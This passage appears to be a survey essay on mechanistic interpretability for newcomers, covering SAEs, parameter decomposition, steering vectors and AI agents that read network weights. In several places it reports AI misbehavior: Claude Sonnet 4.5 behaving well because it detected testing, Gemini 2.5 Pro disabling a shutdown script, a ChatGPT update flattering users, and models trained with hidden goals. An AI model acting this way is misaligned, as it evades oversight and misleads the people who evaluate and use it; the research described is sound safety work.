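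In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, who had worked on early SAEs, argued that the field had inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modeling the mind with networks. From these it took the idea that networks represent things, and that one representation can spread over many neurons or overlap with others. It also took many of its methods. Neuroscientists had long looked for the stimulus that makes a neuron fire most, disabled parts of brains to see what changed, and used the kind of sparse coding on which SAEs rely. He thought the standards matched too, since finding an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump is much the same kind of contribution as finding a human neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston.

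Sharkey described smaller paradigms within this one and called them waves. The first, from about 2012 to 2021, studied individual neurons and ran into trouble when many proved polysemantic. The second began around 2022 with work on superposition and SAEs. By 2025 it had anomalies of its own, including splitting, absorption and the lack of a definition of a feature, and he thought the DeepMind results had put it in crisis.

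His history shows that the field built on work from before 2020. Linear probing, which outperformed SAEs in 2025, is older than the circuits program. But besides inherited concepts and methods, a paradigm in Olah's sense requires agreement on how to recognize a valid answer, and Marks and the DeepMind team disagreed about what a failed probing experiment showed about SAEs. Counting a method that flourished for three years as a small paradigm would also make the term apply to almost any popular technique.

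Sharkey also conceded that his view depends on treating mechanistic interpretability as a branch of neuroscience, and that someone who treats it as part of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic. Olah's original claim was about interpretability within machine learning, so both men can be right.

The difference between "pre-paradigmatic" and "in crisis" is fairly small. Kuhn wrote that research in a crisis looks much like research before a paradigm, except that the disagreements are narrower and better defined. His description of a crisis fits 2025 better than 2020, because in 2020 researchers disagreed about whether networks contained meaningful features at all, and by 2025 they disagreed about whether one family of methods could find them.

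### Easy problems need a standard

A list of graded problems is hard to reconcile with a field that has no standards. Nanda had to know roughly what would count as solving a problem to say that it would take a beginner two weeks. He did know this for toy models, because a claim about how a small network adds numbers predicts which sums it will get wrong, and anyone can check. Researchers disagreed mostly about large models. The field can therefore be both pre-paradigmatic and full of low-hanging fruit if the two descriptions apply to different parts of it, but then the easy problems are concentrated where the field is least pre-paradigmatic.

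SAEs also briefly offered an easy standard for large models. Anyone could try to build an SAE that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active latents, and check the result with a score. This was what Kuhn called puzzle-solving. Kantamneni and colleagues listed eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. But when they compared them as classifiers, the newer designs were only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues advised researchers to spend much less effort on improving the reconstruction score.

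This is more awkward for newcomers than having no standard. A shared score had made progress easy to achieve and recognize, but much of that progress may not have been worthwhile.

### Parameter decomposition in 2026

Sharkey's candidate for a third wave was parameter decomposition, which he and his colleagues had been developing. It breaks up a network's weights, whereas an SAE breaks up its activations. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the network needs for any given input. When a network is adding numbers, for example, it should not need the part that stores the fact that the sky is blue. In 2025 Sharkey said that the approach solved the anomalies only in theory. In the first version, each part took up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced memory use with much smaller parts, each of which reads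 one direction from the activations and writes another.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Sharkey was among the authors, most of whom worked at the interpretability company Goodfire or the training program MATS. They split the model's 24 main weight matrices into nearly 10,000 working parts, an average of 205 of which mattered at each position in a text.

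They also used a much stricter test of whether a part matters. Two parts might cancel each other, so that removing both changes nothing while removing either one does damage. The network must therefore keep working when researchers remove any combination of the supposedly unneeded parts, and during training the method searches for the combinations whose removal does the most harm.

This requirement should prevent feature splitting. If the method divided one mechanism into several narrow copies and marked only one as needed, switching the others back on would distort the output. As expected, when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce a layer's computation, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available.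 The team also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which is relevant to Casper's complaint that the field gave engineers no tools.

The decomposition is still rough. With only the parts it marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful removals, its predictions differed modestly from the original's, by 0.83 on a scale where zero means identical. After 160 steps the figure was 25. The paper argues that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable, but it calls the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" at that level. Some parts also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, as polysemantic neurons do. The model is also much smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, to which Anthropic had applied SAEs two years earlier.

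Sharkey had written that a third wave would also need a new scientific consensus, but the teams behind much of the SAE research have moved in another direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted its focus from ambitious reverse engineering to more directly useful work. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported a similar change at Anthropic. Its team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that doesn't show up in a model's written reasoning. Parameter decomposition may be a better way than SAEs to break models into interpretable parts, but by the end of 2026 both teams had made that problem a lower priority.

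## What newcomers can still do, 2024 to 2026

On July 19, 2024, Nanda added a note to the top of his list of 200 problems. He called the list "fairly out of date" and no longer recommended it as a source of problems to work on. As an example, he said it lacked sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas.

Nanda did not say that people had solved the problems, and most of those in the part of Bailey's spreadsheet described earlier had no linked work. The list was out of date, but it still had open problems. A small transformer was no harder to analyze in 2024 than in 2022, but Nanda now doubted that the results were worth the time, and an easy problem is low-hanging fruit only if its result is worthwhile.

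Nanda's updated advice from 2024 was soon out of date too. In September 2025, he wrote in a new guide for beginners that the field was at the tail end of a fad for incremental SAE research. He meant papers, including some of his own, that made small improvements to the design or tried SAEs on one more task. He still recommended SAEs for exploring behavior that nobody could explain. But a beginner who read the 2024 note and spent a year learning to build better SAEs would have finished around the time Nanda began advising people to work on something else.

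### Open problems without grades

In January 2025 a much larger group published its own list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The paper has 29 authors from 19 organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. The authors include Nanda, his critic Casper, and Joseph Miller, who two years earlier had helped write up the neuron that predicts "an".

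"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" sorts problems by subject and purpose, not by difficulty. It divides reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into parts, work out what each part does, and test that account. It finds open problems at every step. For instance, nobody has a solid theory of how to split a network, and a good account of a part has to cover both what activates it and how it affects later parts. Other problems concern the uses of interpretability, such as predicting how a model will act in new situations, and its link to regulation.

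Few of these problems would suit a beginner as they stand. Sharkey and his collaborators have spent years on the theory of splitting networks, which would rate at least a D in difficulty on Nanda's scale. Some of the problems contain smaller ones. According to the review, a linear probe detects correlations, so it may find information that the network never uses. A beginner could train one probe on one open model, change the activations along the direction it found, and see whether the model's behavior changes as expected. Nanda had already narrowed problems to this size for his readers in 2022, but the review's readers or their mentors have to do it themselves.

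### Learning first, contributing later

In his 2025 guide, Nanda still calls mechanistic interpretability "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own". He gives much the same reasons as before: good teaching materials, modest computing needs and experiments that give quick results. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, including coding a small transformer and learning a few standard techniques.

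One of his exercises is to make a model sound happier. The beginner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs the model on each, and records its activations at a middle layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a steering vector v, which the beginner then adds to the activations x while the model writes:

v = average(happy) − average(sad)

x′ = x + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. A second language model rates the resulting text for happiness, and the ratings should rise.

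Once beginners have learned the basics, Nanda advises them to spend two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each. They should treat these as throwaway work and not worry about whether the results are new. They should attempt full research only after that, in sprints of one or two weeks, and usually drop a project at the end of a sprint unless it looks promising.

This is more modest than what he offered newcomers in 2022. The A problems were about as short, but they were open research questions, and an answer could be a small contribution. In 2025 he presented short projects mainly as practice, and on his timetable a beginner may spend up to two months learning before trying to add anything to the field. That is still short compared with most sciences, but it is better evidence that the field is easy to learn than that it is full of easy results.

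### How the change of strategy affects a beginner's choice

Nanda also wrote in the guide that the dream of completely reverse engineering a model seemed "basically doomed". In his view, models have some high-level structure that people can understand and a very long tail of minor rules of thumb that people cannot. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they now start instead from a goal that matters for safety. They measure progress towards it with a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models.

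Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior. The rate had fallen to zero, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the misaligned behavior returned in about 8 percent of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Smith and his coauthors acknowledge that such a vector might contain something related to misalignment, though they doubt it did here.

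The technique is essentially the one in Nanda's happiness exercise, so a beginner can learn it in an afternoon. Applying it to Sonnet 4.5 required access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have.

The new strategy rules out much of the 2022 list for someone choosing a first serious project. The DeepMind team no longer regards toy models or GPT-2 Small as good default subjects, because they are so unlike the newest models that a researcher may end up studying quirks. Good projects on them are still possible, but the team wants a more convincing reason for doing them, and would probably want one for a study of five-digit addition.

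In other ways the strategy helps outsiders, because the team advises trying the simplest methods first, and these tend to need less computing power. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a setup that would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not need to examine the model's internals. Strictly speaking, this is not mechanistic interpretability, as the team admits of its broader approach, but a newcomer could do a similar study with only paid access to a model.

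A beginner can also use a proxy task to check whether a project has worked, which is otherwise hard to know with large models. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and challenge others to find it. They know the answer because they put the goal there. Such tests can be easier than they look. In one, the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so a sophisticated text search could solve it.

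The DeepMind team writes that newer topics "have more low-hanging fruit", and that it is much easier to have a large impact on the interpretability of reasoning models (models trained to think in writing before they answer) than on SAEs. This is narrower than Nanda's 2022 claim, because the easy problems are now in particular areas and a researcher has to reach them early. Lindsey's team is often among the first to look inside a new Claude model. The DeepMind team says that such access leaves "a lot of low-hanging fruit to stumble upon", but does not expect many of its readers to have it. It adds that when a discovery attracts wide attention, many other people will have the same idea for a follow-up.

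Critics doubted that researchers can choose so well in advance. One commenter on the post argued that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, raises the more practical problem that a proxy task may stop tracking the real goal, and that the team gives no procedure for noticing this. Beginners would struggle to notice it themselves, since that takes research judgment, which Nanda tells them not to expect for some time.

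### Is it still worth trying to understand whole networks?

Others thought the DeepMind team had conceded either too little or too much. Earlier in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had produced little. They reasoned that large networks are complex systems, which people seldom understand by starting from the smallest parts. They recommended working from the top down, beginning with patterns spread across many neurons. If they are right, a beginner who traces circuits is practicing a method that will never work on the models that matter. Steering vectors are closer to what they recommended, so their advice partly agrees with Nanda's.

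One answer is that better tools are still needed. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users extremely. OpenAI's own tests missed the problem, and the company learned of it from users' complaints. This is a good reason to want better tools, but it does not show that studying small parts of a model will supply them.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, addressed that point more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the DeepMind post. He defended the aim of fully understanding networks and argued that the field was making steady progress toward simpler circuits that match what a model does. Part of his evidence was OpenAI's work on training language models in which most weights are zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. Those models are small and take a lot of compute to train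 for what they can do, so the progress he describes has not yet extended to leading models.

Nick Cammarata, who wrote the 2020 circuits article with Olah and now works at Goodfire, offered a more radical defense. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and Olah misread their own evidence for superposition. They had seen a car feature spread across several dog neurons and assumed that later neurons recovered it, but he now reports that nothing does. He also retrained InceptionV1 on the same data and at the same size, with ordinary improvements to its design. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original made sense to people, but he says that 99 to 100 percent of those in the new version do.

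His results on language models are more tentative. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He thinks neurons that seem to have a jumble of meanings have often grown from one meaning into related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

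If this holds up, it is very good news for beginners. They could study the neurons of large models directly, without an expensive SAE, and Olah's remark that anyone who looked carefully inside a network would find something new could apply there. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on which weak activations he ignores and what he counts as one job. The tests of random SAEs also showed that people and models can find readable labels for things the network may not use. A neuron's label has to predict what happens when someone changes the neuron, and Cammarata's estimates mostly concern the labels, not those predictions.

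### How many people are already there?

When Amodei recommended the field in November 2024, he guessed that it had perhaps 100 people. A year later, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers in pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 in reverse engineering. The two estimates shouldn't be added, because Sharkey is listed under both. Full-time equivalents are also a poor guide to how many beginners work on interpretability in their spare time.

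We can't tell from these numbers whether Segerie was right in 2023 that too many junior researchers were going into interpretability. Two hundred people is a tiny fraction of the machine learning field, and Nanda says that 99 percent of machine learning researchers neglect the subject. It may still be too many if most of them study the same few questions, or if they are needed more in other kinds of safety research. The DeepMind team was asked, in effect, whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded, and said it was hard to tell.

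The best evidence that newcomers can still contribute comes from mentoring programs. Nanda supervises researchers through MATS, a program that pairs people with experienced mentors for several months. He wrote in 2025 that people totally new to mechanistic interpretability often published a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining him. However, he chooses these researchers and meets with them every week, so their record shows what selected people can do with a very good mentor.

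Some participants are not beginners. Javier Ferrando had already written a review of the field's methods when he and Oscar Obeso, working in the program, found SAE latents that respond to whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. By turning these latents up or down, they could make the model invent an answer or claim not to know one.

Nobody seems to have published data tracking a group of beginners from their first tutorial to a paper or a job. Without such data, nobody can say what share succeeds, how long it takes, or whether entry has become harder since 2022. Programs report on the people they accept, but there is no record of those who worked alone and gave up.

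Hardware is now less of an obstacle for newcomers than finding a good question. In 2022 Nanda's free notebook could run models up to GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters. In October 2026 Anthropic described a tool from its fellows program that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The team released the code and a free online demonstration on an open model with 27 billion parameters, over 75 times as many as GPT-2 Medium.

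### What AI agents change

In his 2025 guide, Nanda wrote that language models struggled to beat experts but often beat novices. He found his MATS participants strikingly better than those of six months earlier, and credited much of the improvement to models that helped them write code. He noted that basic agents could already find hidden goals that researchers had trained into models. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is about the size of the smaller A problems.

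The most discussed test so far appeared in November 2026. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of four small networks that had learned to play simple video games. It named the right game for all four without running any code. The next day Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reported that a much smaller open model could do it too.

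The task is easier than it sounds. Each network has 17,253 weights and constants, and 16,000 of them connect its first layer to the squares of a 10-by-10 grid, which have labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to measure how strongly the network responds to each square. For Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle to hit a ball, the resulting picture shows the player's position as a line along the bottom. He concluded that a smart human researcher could do everything in the paper.

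That is a fair reply to the claim that the model is superhuman, but it is unlikely to reassure a beginner. A good A problem had a small network, a clear question and a short calculation, and a model that runs on a laptop can now answer at least one such question.

In a more impressive experiment, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to get stuck in loops while reasoning. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights, which raised the model's score on a set of math problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that Astra had written Python programs to make the edit, whereas the summary suggested that it had just read the weights. The distinction matters less here, because human researchers write programs too. The edit also fixed a real fault in a real model, which is what Casper had asked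 interpretability researchers to do.

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) warned that the eight experiments are not equally strong. Some rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Naming the game a network plays is also a much smaller achievement than explaining how the network plays it. Quirke and Barez described an algorithm for addition in enough detail to predict which sums would go wrong, and the game experiment did not require that level of detail. Nobody seems to have published the results of setting agents to work on Nanda's list, so we don't know how many of the A problems they could finish unaided.

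Agents probably reduce the value of a beginner's results more than the value of doing the work. Someone who analyzes a small network by hand still learns how to test an explanation, and will need that skill when an agent produces twenty plausible explanations in an hour. Nanda warned in 2022 that junior researchers tend to build elaborate accounts and miss simple ones. An agent that writes fluently makes this mistake easier to make and harder to spot. Cammarata, who wants researchers to run experiments "at agentic scale", describes an automated tool that labeled a neuron for the *Titanic* as having unrelated functions. The tool had examined only the preceding words, so it missed that the neuron was often predicting "boat".

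The leading companies' needs are also moving away from what an outsider can easily do. Lindsey says Anthropic's team wants more safety work now, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning catches less. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved in ways that affected real people, and the company needs to find out what the model was "thinking" at the time. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The DeepMind team's study of shutdown, which relied on Gemini's written reasoning, needed few resources and was a sensible example to follow for a first project in 2025, but a similar study may reveal less about a model that writes out less of its reasoning. Newcomers can practice looking for unwritten reasoning in open models, where tools like the one from Anthropic's fellows program are free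 to use. Investigating an incident that involves Claude requires access to Claude's activations, so they would have to join Anthropic or work with someone there.
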